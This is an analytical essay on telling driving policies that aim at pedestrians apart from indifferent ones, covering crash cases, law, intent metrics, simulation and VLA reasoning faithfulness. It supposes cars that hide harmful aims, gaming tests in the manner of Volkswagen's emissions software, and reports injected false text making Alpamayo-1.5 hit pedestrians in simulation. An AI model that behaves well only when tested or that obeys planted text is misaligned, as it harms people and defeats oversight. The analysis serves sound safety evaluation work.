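Suppose the pedestrian steps out from behind the truck when the car is 12 metres away. If the car travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and then brakes at a constant rate a, it needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

With the fuzzy safety model's reaction time of 0.75 seconds and hardest braking of 6 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s (22 mph) needs 7.5 + 8.3 = 15.8 metres to stop, so it hits her. If the car braked as hard as NIEON, it would need 13.5 metres, which is still too long. The table adds two lower speeds and a slippery road on which the car can brake at only 2 m/s². It leaves out the short time brakes take to build up force.

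| Approach speed | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | Needs 15.8 m, hits her at 6.8 m/s | Needs 32.5 m, hits her at 9.1 m/s |
| 7 m/s | Needs 9.3 m, stops in time | Needs 17.5 m, hits her at 4.7 m/s |
| 5 m/s | Needs 5.8 m, stops in time | Needs 10.0 m, stops in time |

The result depends on when the comparison starts. If the reference driver takes over at 10 m/s, just as the pedestrian appears, the reference driver also hits her and the car passes the test. A reference driver who had chosen the approach speed might have slowed to 5 m/s and stopped in time, even on the slippery road.

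Scanlon and colleagues designed NIEON to take over at the car's own speed so that they could measure emergency reactions separately from the driving that leads up to an emergency. A car that always approaches hidden crosswalks too fast can therefore compare well with it.

### The Santa Monica crash

A real crash in January 2026 raised the same problem. A Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of the Waymo car from behind a large SUV. The road was dry, and the Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The child reported minor injuries.

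Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car braked to under 6 mph before hitting a child. It estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both braked equally hard, the difference means the car started braking about a quarter of a second sooner.

The approach speed mattered at least as much. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here about 17² − 6² = 253. Since 15² is 225, a car travelling at 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching her. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, but it shows that a comparison starting at 17 mph leaves out a large effect of the approach speed.

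The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, is investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Such a comparison omits this question, which investigators can answer without deciding whether the car was trying to avoid children.

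### The careful and competent driver

British law has a standard that covers the approach to a pedestrian as well as the braking. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive carelessly if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. They drive dangerously if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Neither offence requires intent to hit someone. In civil law, too, the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), although she was doing her best.

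The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard to self-driving cars. It requires the government to write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

A court can apply the careful-driver standard without specifying the driver's reaction time, but a simulator can't. The standard also leaves open whether to compare safety overall or in each kind of situation. A fleet could be safer than careful drivers overall and still handle one kind of crossing worse than any of them would. Waymo's 35 groups are meant to catch this problem, though better results in the same group can still hide a bad one.

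### When two crash records match

The main objection to these tests is that they can give the same result for a car that aims at people and one that only fails to avoid them. Suppose a reference driver hits five pedestrians in 1,000 simulated conflicts and two cars hit three each, so both pass. One brakes a little late on wet roads, while the other brakes perfectly unless a collision would look unavoidable, in which case it lets the collision happen. The insurance-fraud car that Judson and colleagues imagine could pass in the same way.

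Counting collisions can also hide an improvement. Kusano and colleagues report that one software release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in a group of scenarios where pedestrians crossed in front of the car. The earlier release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. After examining what the car was doing, Waymo's engineers judged the new behaviour more conservative and made no further changes.

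Supporters of objective tests can reply that more scenarios would expose the aiming car, because to gain much from aiming it would eventually have to hit someone a careful driver would have avoided. Objective tests also handle indifference better, which is a considerable advantage for keeping dangerous cars off the road. In the crosswalk experiment, the intent test was inconclusive for the reckless driver, but comparing that driver with a reference driver would show a failure wherever it hit a pedestrian who could have been avoided.

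The distinction still matters to victims and courts. A pedestrian hit by a car that was built to hit them has suffered a different wrong from one hit by a car that braked late, even if their injuries are the same. Murder convictions and punitive damages depend on such differences. Britain has objective driving offences, but the law of murder still applies to a driver who deliberately runs somebody over.

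Ayres and Balkin still consider intent when a human has the bad purpose. They would treat someone who prompts a chatbot to defame a public figure as acting with malice. By the same reasoning, an engineer who builds a car to kill people should answer for that purpose. Their approach is less useful when a policy has learned to aim at people and nobody wanted it to.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, based on a list of factors, without making the system a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang would also consider the system's apparent goals, as evidence about its makers. Either approach could be used to record that a car had aimed at its victim.

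### What intent would add to a recall or a ban

Regulators can have dangerous cars repaired without having to show intent. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports a recall after Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. This behavior was reason enough for the recall, whether the software had missed the closures or ignored them.

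The reason for a failure still matters when repairing it. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for fully installing the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

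If a car passes a school bus because it doesn't detect the stop sign on the bus's side, engineers need to improve its perception. If it detects the sign and drives on because waiting loses too many points, better perception won't help, and they need to change how it weighs delay against danger. If a policy gained something from hitting people, blocking one kind of collision might only lead to another, so the engineers would have to replace the policy.

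A finding of intent could matter most when a regulator is deciding whether to ban a fleet with a good safety record. If the cars only fail to avoid people, and hit fewer of them than human drivers do, the regulator might reasonably leave the cars on the road while engineers improve them. A low collision rate is less reassuring if the policy aims at people, because it may just have had few chances to hit them. Collisions could rise sharply when the fleet moves to a city with busier crosswalks, even with the same software.

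## Whether the tests separate aiming from indifference

A regulator could base a ban on what a policy aims at only if some test can tell an aiming policy from an indifferent one. In the crosswalk experiment, the reckless driver, which ignored the pedestrian's position, had an intention quotient of 0.53, about midway between the hitter and the cautious driver. Cano Córdoba reads the 0.53 as evidence of intentional hitting "in a lower magnitude", which may or may not be enough, depending on the thresholds. But a policy that ignores where the pedestrian is can't be trying to hit her, even slightly.

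### One scale for hitting and avoiding

The middle score follows from the formula. The quotient for avoiding the pedestrian is 1 minus the quotient for hitting her, because the best possible chance of avoiding her is 1 − P_min and the worst is 1 − P_max:

avoidance quotient = ((1 − P) − (1 − P_max)) / (P_max − P_min) = (P_max − P) / (P_max − P_min)

An indifferent policy should score low on both quotients, because it tries neither to hit the pedestrian nor to avoid her. But the two quotients always add up to 1, so no policy can score low on both. The reckless driver scores 0.53 for hitting and therefore 0.47 for avoiding. Anyone who takes the first score as weak evidence of aiming has to take the second as almost equally strong evidence of care.

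The scale therefore has aiming at one end, careful avoidance at the other, and no separate category for indifference. A quotient of 0.5 means only that the collision probability was halfway between the lowest and highest possible. An indifferent policy can score 0.5 or close to either end, depending on where the pedestrian is.

### The same policy in two situations

An invented example shows how far the score can move. In one situation, the pedestrian is straight ahead of the car, and the collision probability can be anything from 0.05 to 0.90. In the other, she is off to the side, and the car could hit her only by turning towards her or waiting for her to step out. The collision probability there can be anything from 0 to 0.70. An investigator examines one case of each.

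| Policy | P, straight ahead | P, to the side | Quotient, straight ahead | Quotient, to the side | Pooled quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Indifferent | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Aiming | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Aiming, badly trained | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Pooling works the same way as for the states of a trace. For the indifferent policy, it gives (0.75 + 0.02) / (0.85 + 0.70), or 0.50.

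The indifferent policy scores 0.88 when the pedestrian is straight ahead and 0.03 when the pedestrian is to the side, although the car drives the same way and only the pedestrian's position differs. Under the thresholds from the crosswalk experiment, the first score counts as evidence of intentional behaviour and the second as evidence of non-intentional behaviour.

Pooling separates the indifferent policy from the well-trained aiming one only because the investigator looked at both situations equally often. If the pedestrian were straight ahead in more than about 82% of cases, the indifferent policy's pooled quotient would pass 0.75 and the verdict would be intent. If she were straight ahead in fewer than about 22%, the quotient would drop below 0.25. The well-trained aiming policy's quotient stays between 0.93 and 0.98 whatever the mix. The reckless driver's quotient probably also depended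 on the mix. It settled at 0.53 while the software sampled from fixed ranges of road conditions and pedestrian behaviour, and other ranges could have given a different figure.

The badly trained policy in the last row aims at the pedestrian in both situations but often misses. Its pooled quotient is the same as the indifferent policy's, so a middling score is not a reliable sign of recklessness or negligence, though Cano Córdoba suggests it can be. The separate scores distinguish the two policies, which is a good reason to report the quotient for each kind of situation.

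### Scenarios where hitting takes effort

The pedestrian at the side is a good test of aiming because the car will rarely hit her unless it drives differently than it would on an empty road. Cano Córdoba draws the same contrast, writing that a driver who wanted to do harm would wait until the pedestrian was vulnerable, while a reckless or negligent one would not care what she was doing.

The scope of agency does not identify the scenarios that separate aiming from indifference. In the example, it is higher when the pedestrian is straight ahead (0.85) than when she is to the side (0.70). Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow the software to favour scenarios with a high scope of agency when it selects counterfactuals. Here, that would favour the straight-ahead scenario, which can't separate the two.

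An investigator could also run the policy with the pedestrian deleted from its input and calculate how often the resulting path would have hit her. Suppose this probability, P_0, is 0.80 with the pedestrian straight ahead and 0.02 with her to the side. An indifferent policy's real collision probability equals P_0 in both situations, because its driving doesn't depend on her. A careful policy can bring the probability below P_0, and an aiming policy can raise it above P_0. Investigators therefore need the pedestrian straight ahead to test for care, because the probability can fall much further from 0.80 than from 0.02. They need her to the side to test for aiming, because it can rise much further from 0.02 than from 0.80.

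The two questions in the soid experiment similarly test for different things. Asking whether a different turn signal might have made the car wait tests for care, and asking whether it would have waited after arriving first tests for aiming. The planned answers for the impatient car were "no" to both, which put it in its own category rather than halfway between the others. Judson and colleagues also point out that the standard and pathological cars would have the same explanation for entering the intersection, which is that a crash was unlikely and moving brought the car closer to its goal. A question about that decision alone could not have distinguished them.

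### A measure with a zero point

Another way to make room for indifference is to set the zero of the scale at random behaviour instead of perfect avoidance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a scale. The score measures how much it helps, when predicting a system's actions, to assume that the system pursues a given goal.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements are just as predictable. In a footnote, they describe a signed version of the measure, which would give that mouse −0.69.

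The same calculation works with a pedestrian in place of the cheese. Suppose she is equally likely to be in the left or right lane, and the car must choose a lane. On the signed version, a car that always hits her scores 0.69 and one that always avoids her scores −0.69. An indifferent car that always takes the left lane hits her half the time and scores 0, because assuming it wants to hit her, or to avoid her, doesn't help predict its choice.

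This gives indifference a distinct score, but only if the scenarios are balanced. If the pedestrian is in the left lane 90% of the time, the same indifferent car scores 0.37, higher than the mouse that usually goes to the cheese. If she is always in the left lane, it scores 0.69, the same as the aiming car. No measure based on behaviour could separate the two cars in that case, because they do the same thing.

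### What the analyst chooses

An investigator can also change the result by choosing which policies go in the comparison set. Suppose a car's collision probability is 0.60, and the possible range is from 0.05 to 0.95. Its quotient is 0.61, which is inconclusive. The 0.95 may come from a policy that drives onto the pavement to chase the pedestrian. If the investigator leaves out such policies as unrealistic, the top of the range might fall to 0.70. The quotient then rises to 0.85 with a scope of agency of 0.65, which counts as evidence of intent even though the car's behaviour hasn't changed.

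The car in the crosswalk model can only brake, accelerate or coast, so no policy could make it chase a pedestrian across the pavement. A policy could aim at a pedestrian only through timing. An experiment with steering would be a better test, because it could include pedestrians whom the car would have to turn towards.

The definition of a collision could matter even more. If the software used the "or" printed between the two distance conditions, driving past the pedestrian and waiting well back while she crossed would both count as hitting her. Hardly any policy could avoid both, so the scope of agency would be close to 0. The reported scopes of 0.50 to 0.64 suggest that the software used a narrower condition. The code repository that accompanies the 2023 paper should show which condition it used.

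Even joined by "and", the 5-metre limits would distort the test. The car's sideways position in the model varies over only 10 metres, so a car in the middle of that strip is within 5 metres of all of it. It would count as hitting a pedestrian standing at the edge as it drove by. That removes many of the scenarios where hitting takes effort and raises the score of a car that is merely driving along.

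The choice of counterfactual traces has a similar effect. They must all end in a collision, and in the thesis version the car and the pedestrian keep their positions from the real crash, so she always ends up in front of the car. A trace comes closest to showing a pedestrian at the side of the road in its early moments, before she has stepped out.

This problem would be worse for someone studying a fleet's real crashes. Suppose the indifferent car from the example hits 80 of 100 pedestrians straight ahead and 2 of 100 to the side. Pooling only the 82 crashes gives a quotient of 0.87, which wrongly indicates intent. Pooling all 200 encounters, including the near misses and uneventful passes, gives 0.50, which shows that the car was not seeking people out.

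Auditing every state near the pedestrian, which the method also permits, would include those uneventful passes. But it would distort the result in a different way, because each state would count once for its scope of agency, no matter how often the car encounters it in traffic.

Checking for a verdict after every batch of traces makes it more likely that an unusual run of scenarios will decide the result, so fixing the number of traces in advance would be safer. The repeated checks probably made little difference in this experiment. Sampling stopped for the hitter and the cautious driver at scopes of 0.52 and 0.50, right at the threshold, but the reckless driver's 100 traces averaged 0.64. Since the scope doesn't depend on the policy, more sampling would probably have raised the other two figures too.

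The published averages imply that the first five counterfactual traces for the hitter had an average scope of about 0.36, and the next fifteen about 0.57. If the sampling was uniform, as Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe it, every batch should average roughly the same. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the figures are averages over five runs that differed little from one another. The jump would make sense if the software was more likely to select traces with a high scope, but then the speed of the verdict would also depend on that bias.

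### The misread speed sign

All of these calculations use the real positions of the car and the pedestrian, so they can go wrong when the car's beliefs differ from reality. In Cano Córdoba's example, a car's perception software confuses 30 and 80 on speed-limit signs, so the car accelerates to 80 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. His method could produce evidence that the car was speeding intentionally, though only in low-speed areas, while an inspection of its beliefs might show that it was trying to keep to the limit.

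The finding would be as strong as the method allows. The car could certainly have stayed under 30 km/h and could certainly have exceeded it, so the scope of agency is 1. It always exceeds the limit, so the quotient is also 1.

Cano Córdoba replies that for other road users this is no accident. The car speeds every time it meets such a sign, so he calls the flaw "functionally equivalent to intentional overspeeding", meaning that the behaviour is the same. That is a good reason to take the car off the road but a weaker one to call the speeding intentional, because the 2023 paper was meant to distinguish intentional outcomes from negligent designs and accidents, and a car that can't read a 30 sign is a plausible case of negligent design.

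Investigators can also tell the two cars apart by testing them outside 30 zones. In a 50 zone, a car that aims to speed would drive too fast, while the faulty car would read the sign correctly and obey it. If the fault also makes the software read 80 as 30, the faulty car will drive at 30 in 80 zones, which a car that aims to speed would have no reason to do.

soid gives a more direct answer because it starts with a log of what the car perceived. If the log records a limit of 80 and the car drove at 80, the car obeyed the limit it perceived, and its quotient for exceeding that limit is 0 instead of 1. The investigator can then change the logged limit to 30 and check whether the program would still have chosen 80. If it would have slowed down, the fault is in the perception software; if not, the misreading doesn't excuse the speeding.

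The same kind of fault can make a careful car appear to aim at a pedestrian. Suppose she is standing at the right-hand edge of the road, and a misaligned camera places her two metres further left, in the car's lane. The car steers right to go around her and hits her. Driving straight would have missed her, so even a test based on effort would misclassify this as aiming. The log would show the car steering away from where its software had placed her. When the investigator reruns the decision with her correct position, a careful policy should pass her safely.

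Beliefs also affect what counts as a fair comparison. Every policy in the crosswalk model chooses its action from the full state, which includes the pedestrian's position even when the truck hides her. P_min can therefore come from a policy that brakes for someone no real car could have seen. Suppose such a policy could reduce the collision probability to 0.05, but a car relying on its own sensors could only reduce it to 0.30. If P_max is 0.90, a careful car with a collision probability of 0.35 gets a quotient of 0.35 when compared with policies that use the full state, which is inconclusive. Compared with policies that have the same view of the road, it gets 0.08, which points towards avoidance.

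Investigators could restrict the comparison set to policies that use only what the car perceived. Cano Córdoba and colleagues refer to their MDP at one point as a model of the agent's knowledge, but the crosswalk model represents the actual street. To represent the car's knowledge as well, it would need both the pedestrian's real position and the position the car's software perceived. Policies would choose actions from the perceived position, and the model would count collisions from the real one. This would make the model larger, and someone would have to estimate how often the perception software makes each kind of mistake.

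### Policies written for the test

The three hand-written crosswalk policies were easy cases. The policy that aimed at pedestrians was good at hitting them, and the cautious one did not have a faulty camera. The researchers did not include a badly trained aiming policy or a careful one that misplaced the pedestrian, either of which could have produced a misleading score.

Cano Córdoba has not carried out the human-subject study he recommends, and even if people's impressions matched the quotient, both could be wrong. People who watched an indifferent car drive straight into a pedestrian might also think it had aimed at her, especially if they never saw it drive past somebody at the side of the road.

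A blind trial would be a more direct test. One team could train policies with known reward functions, making some of the policies clumsy or impairing their perception, and another team could try to classify the policies without seeing the reward functions. The soid experiment came closer to this because its three cars were trained on different rewards, but the researchers knew those rewards when they chose their questions.

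## Whether the tests work on cars now on the road

The policies in the crosswalk and soid experiments were simple and easy to classify. The crosswalk model had about 120,000 states, and soid's cars ran small programs. Cars now on the road run large neural networks on streams of sensor data, so investigators can't list their states or follow every path through their code.

### What current cars run

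Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three main parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The encoder outputs a list of nearby objects and embeddings, which are long rows of numbers whose meaning the network learned in training. A vision-language model, trained on images and text, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle next to a clear lane. A world decoder then predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car.

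Waymo's large models are too big to run on a car, so the company trains smaller "student" networks to reproduce their output. A separate validation layer on the car checks each path the student network produces. Investigators would need to test the student network and the validation layer together, because the large model may drive differently.

Tesla began a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the cars rely on cameras alone, and one end-to-end system handles both perception and planning. Developers train such a system to turn sensor input into driving output instead of writing the steps in between.

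*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a research model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that writes a short explanation before planning roughly the next six seconds of driving. The largest version has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. In road tests, it took 99 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path.

Even a deliberately simple driving network has an enormous number of possible inputs. The baseline model in *WOD-E2E* (2025) combines the views from eight cameras into one image of 768 by 768 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that is about 1.8 million numbers, while the crosswalk model describes a moment with about ten. Making the crosswalk model more realistic would also enlarge it quickly. For example, adding a second pedestrian, who could stand in any of 976 positions on the grid, could raise the number of states to about 117 million.

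Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a correct model of the street and that someone has to translate a neural network into a policy for that model.

### Estimating the probabilities by simulation

Statistical model checking avoids the translation. Investigators run the car's software in a simulator many times from the same starting point and count the collisions. A standard formula gives a sufficient number of runs:

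n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimated collision probability, and δ is the acceptable chance that the error exceeds ε.

| Acceptable error | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | About 1.8 million | About 2.6 million |

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of states, which is the main advantage over exact model checking. But ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs, and investigators need a new set for every moment they analyse. Analysing fifty moments before a crash, each with an error of at most 0.01, would take over 900,000 runs.

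Small errors matter most when the car had little influence. Suppose each of the three probabilities could be wrong by 0.01, and the car's own probability is halfway between the other two. The intention quotient could then be anywhere from 0.475 to 0.525 if the scope of agency is 0.80, but anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70 if the scope is 0.10.

A bigger problem is that simulating the car gives only its own collision probability. To estimate P_max and P_min, investigators would have to train one policy to hit the pedestrian and another to avoid her, and neither would be perfect. Suppose the true values are 0.05 for P_min, 0.60 for the car and 0.90 for P_max, so the quotient is 0.65. If the policy trained to hit her reaches only 0.70, the quotient rises to 0.85, which would wrongly count as evidence of intent. If the policy trained to avoid her reaches only 0.30, the quotient falls to 0.50. A company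 under investigation would have good reason to question how well the investigators had trained the policy meant to hit her.

Comparing the car's collision probability with and without the pedestrian in its input avoids this problem, because both figures come from the car's own software.

### Replaying the crash

Investigators could also load the log of a crash into a simulator and test how the software version that was driving responds when details of the event are changed. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can start from a recorded drive and continue it with generated camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, the traffic lights, the weather and what other road users do.

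Simulators that only reconstruct recorded images have trouble when the car takes a very different route, because no camera captured the view from there. Waymo's simulator fills in the missing views with a learned model. The result looks realistic, but some of it is a guess. If the simulator shows a pedestrian coming out from behind a truck 0.2 seconds too early, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has two extra metres to react.

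Waymo also builds its driver and its simulator from the same foundation model. If that model represents people in dark clothing poorly, the simulator might draw them in a way that hides the driver's weakness. An investigator should therefore start by replaying the crash unchanged to see whether the car behaves as it did on the road. If the software makes random choices, the investigator must repeat the run or use the original random numbers. The company must also have kept the old software, since Waymo trains improved versions on flawed driving from the road.

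Investigators could test whether the car was responding to the pedestrian at all by deleting her from the camera images. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with objects named in driving models' explanations of their actions. They marked the object in every frame, then used image-editing software to fill in the background and remove shadows and reflections. Five people rated samples of the edits, giving an average score of 4.61 out of 5. The researchers threw out any scene with a visible trace of the object, such as the red glow from a deleted car's taillights.

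Deleting the pedestrian from Waymo's list of objects would be easier but less reliable. The embeddings also carry sensor information to the path planner, so the network might still respond to her.

### Simpler policies and proofs about networks

Another option is to train a surrogate, a small policy that imitates the network within the crosswalk model. Model checkers can analyse a surrogate exactly, but the verdict applies to the real car only where the surrogate and the car behave alike. If a pedestrian is close to the car in 1% of the sampled states, a surrogate that matches the network in 99% of all sampled states could still be wrong in every state where a pedestrian is close. Investigators should measure the match separately for states near pedestrians, then run the original network in the scenarios that decided the verdict.

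A neural-network verifier tries to prove that for every input in a given range, the network's output stays within certain limits. In principle, it could prove that a car brakes for a pedestrian anywhere between 10 and 20 metres ahead, much as soid does for ordinary code.

Verification is difficult because there are so many cases. A common kind of artificial neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input is 2d − 30, where d is the distance to the pedestrian, it ranges from −10 to 10 as d goes from 10 to 20, so the verifier has to consider both cases. Fifty such neurons could produce about a million billion combinations. Faster verifiers calculate outer limits for the output instead, but these may be too wide to settle the question.

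The question is also hard to express in pixels. A verifier can easily handle a range in which every pixel may be slightly brighter or darker, but no simple range of pixel values represents the pedestrian being two metres further left. Verifiers are therefore better suited to a small network that receives positions and speeds than to one that receives camera images. If Waymo's validation layer is ordinary code, soid's approach might work on it, but it would show only which paths the layer blocks, not why the network proposed them.

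### Inferring a reward function

Ward and colleagues' definition of intent requires knowing what the policy values. Engineers who train a car by trial and error have a record of its reward function, but a car trained to imitate human drivers may never have had one. Inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded driving to infer a reward function that would explain it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest this as a possible first step when investigators can't inspect a policy's inner workings, provided the result is accurate enough.

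However, many reward functions fit the same driving. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. If every reward is zero, all policies are equally good, so this function fits any car. Engineers can also add rewards that cancel out. Suppose a car gains 5 points when it comes near a pedestrian and loses them when it moves away or the drive ends. The total for every drive stays the same, so the best policy does too. An investigator who recovered this function might see the reward for approaching pedestrians and wrongly conclude that the policy aims at them.

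A recording of a car driving into the pedestrian at the crosswalk isn't enough to tell whether its policy is aiming or indifferent, because the recording fits both reward functions. More recordings help only if they include situations where the two policies would behave differently, such as one where hitting someone takes effort.

The method also usually assumes that the car is good at achieving its goal. If a misaligned camera makes a car steer into people it is trying to avoid, the simplest explanation of its driving under this assumption may be that it is rewarded for hitting them.

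### Cars that write down their reasons

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, seem easier to test because they generate a written reason before they plan a path. For example, a model might output that the car is slowing down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. If a car's log contained "speed up to reach the pedestrian", that would seem to show that the policy aims at pedestrians.

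Whether the model's text states its motive depends on how the model uses the text. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They also show that a model can write text that fits both the scene and the path while calculating the path in some other way. So agreement between the text and the driving is not enough to establish a motive.

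A driving model's explanation may also describe the street incorrectly. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than half of one model's explanations match the scene.

It is not clear how much of this applies to robotaxis. A diagram of Waymo's system in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) includes the label "rationales & text tokens", but that doesn't establish that the cars write explanations on the road or save them. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov uses the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car to explain why the system needs a fast sensor module. In a crash like the one at the crosswalk, the car may react through that module before any written reasoning could affect what it does.

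### Does the text govern the path?

Researchers can test whether a model's text affects its planned path by replacing the text while keeping the images the same. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the results differed between models.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues trained their own models on about 50,000 samples from recorded drives. The models scored 92.6 for planning three seconds ahead whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. A model with neither reasoning nor images scored 92.9. But the score of a model with both fell to 54.6 without the written data on its speed, recent movement and route. The models had mostly learned to continue the car's current motion.

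When the researchers replaced the decision in the text with one that contradicted it, the score stayed almost the same, at 92.4. They also mirrored the record of the car's recent sideways movement, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre changed direction, but in every sample they inspected, the text still gave reasons for the original one.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) tested existing models in a driving simulator. When the researchers gave one model, ORION, a text from a moment when it had braked, the distance it planned to cover over three seconds fell by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect (0.85 metres). The text clearly influenced ORION's path, but not through the meaning of the words. ORION's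 text and driving still usually agreed, probably because both responded to the same images.

Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, did respond to the meaning of text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian made it travel 14.9 metres less than normal in about six seconds. Nguyen and colleagues then put a real obstacle in the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car always stopped without the false text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. It never hit a stopped car. The researchers warn that the text probably has more influence in the simulator than it would on real roads, because the simulated scenes are unfamiliar to Alpamayo.

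The false text made a careful policy drive like an indifferent one. If a model's own mistaken text caused such a crash, an investigator could replace the text with a correct description and see whether the car stopped, as they could with a faulty sensor reading.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, got a different result for Alpamayo-1.5. In the one scene they tested this way, contradictory texts did not change the model's path. Across 13 models, they also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between how well a model answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurately it planned.

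Manalu and colleagues provide better evidence on how much the text matters, because they tested the Alpamayo models on 349 recorded drives of the kind the models are designed for. They measured how much more each change to the text altered the path than a harmless rewording did, then expressed the difference as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
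|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 6.8% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| AutoVLA | 25.9% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION (other recordings) | 7.4% | About 0 | 4.4% |

Contradictory text changed Alpamayo-1.5's path by up to a fifth as much as blinding it did. That is between the strong effect in Uber's simulator and the lack of any effect in the single scene, and it fits the idea that text matters more when the images are less informative. Deleting the text had almost no effect, so the car didn't need its own explanation to choose its path, even though a false one could change it. An investigator who finds that inserted text changes a car's path therefore can't conclude that the original text caused the crash.

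The researchers also checked whether each model's path went in the direction its text described. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 cases on one set of recordings, even though the meaning of its text had little influence on its path. Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, about what guessing would achieve. This comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended. A car that nudges left around a parked truck on a road that bends right will still end up to the right. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were full turns and easier to score.

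All of these models learned ordinary driving, so the experiments don't show whether the written reasoning of a policy that aimed at pedestrians would mention that aim. For now, written reasoning is best used to find suspicious statements that investigators can test, since reassuring statements don't rule out such an aim.

Developers are trying to make the explanations more reliable. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to penalise explanations that didn't fit the scene, the path or their own earlier steps. This improved the researchers' measure of faithfulness by 4% over an existing method. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes taking the training explanations from a rule-based planner's record of its constraints, safety checks and scores. Those explanations would accurately describe the planner, but a network trained to copy its explanations and paths could still learn the two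 separately.

### What a clean result covers

Someone could build a policy that behaves well except under rare conditions, much as Volkswagen's software kept emissions low only during tests. If investigators find no sign that a policy aims at pedestrians, that result is therefore evidence only about the conditions they tested.

If 3,000 randomly chosen simulations show no sign of aiming, investigators can be 95% confident that such a sign would appear in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 simulations chosen the same way. They learn nothing about situations their simulator never produces. A sign of aiming is easier to check when one does appear, because anyone with the software and the scenario can run the simulation again.

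## What a court would need from the evidence

Suppose the pedestrian from the crosswalk crash sues, and her lawyers suspect that the policy aimed at her. They could rerun the crash if they had the software and the log, but the manufacturer holds both, so they have to start by requesting records.

### Getting the software and the records

| Record | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Crash log, including what the software perceived | To separate an indifferent policy from a careful one that lost track of the pedestrian |
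| The software version that was driving, with its network weights | To rerun the decision in altered scenes |
| The code around the network | To use soid, and to find faults outside the network |
| The simulator and its settings | To estimate collision probabilities |
| Reward function, test reports and messages | To establish what the makers wanted and knew |

Judson and colleagues assume that investigators have the program because its controller has granted access. They analyse the whole program as it runs, so a company that handed over only the network's weights would leave out code that may contain the fault. The pedestrian's expert also has to be able to run the network, because nobody can tell what a network with billions of parameters will do by reading its files.

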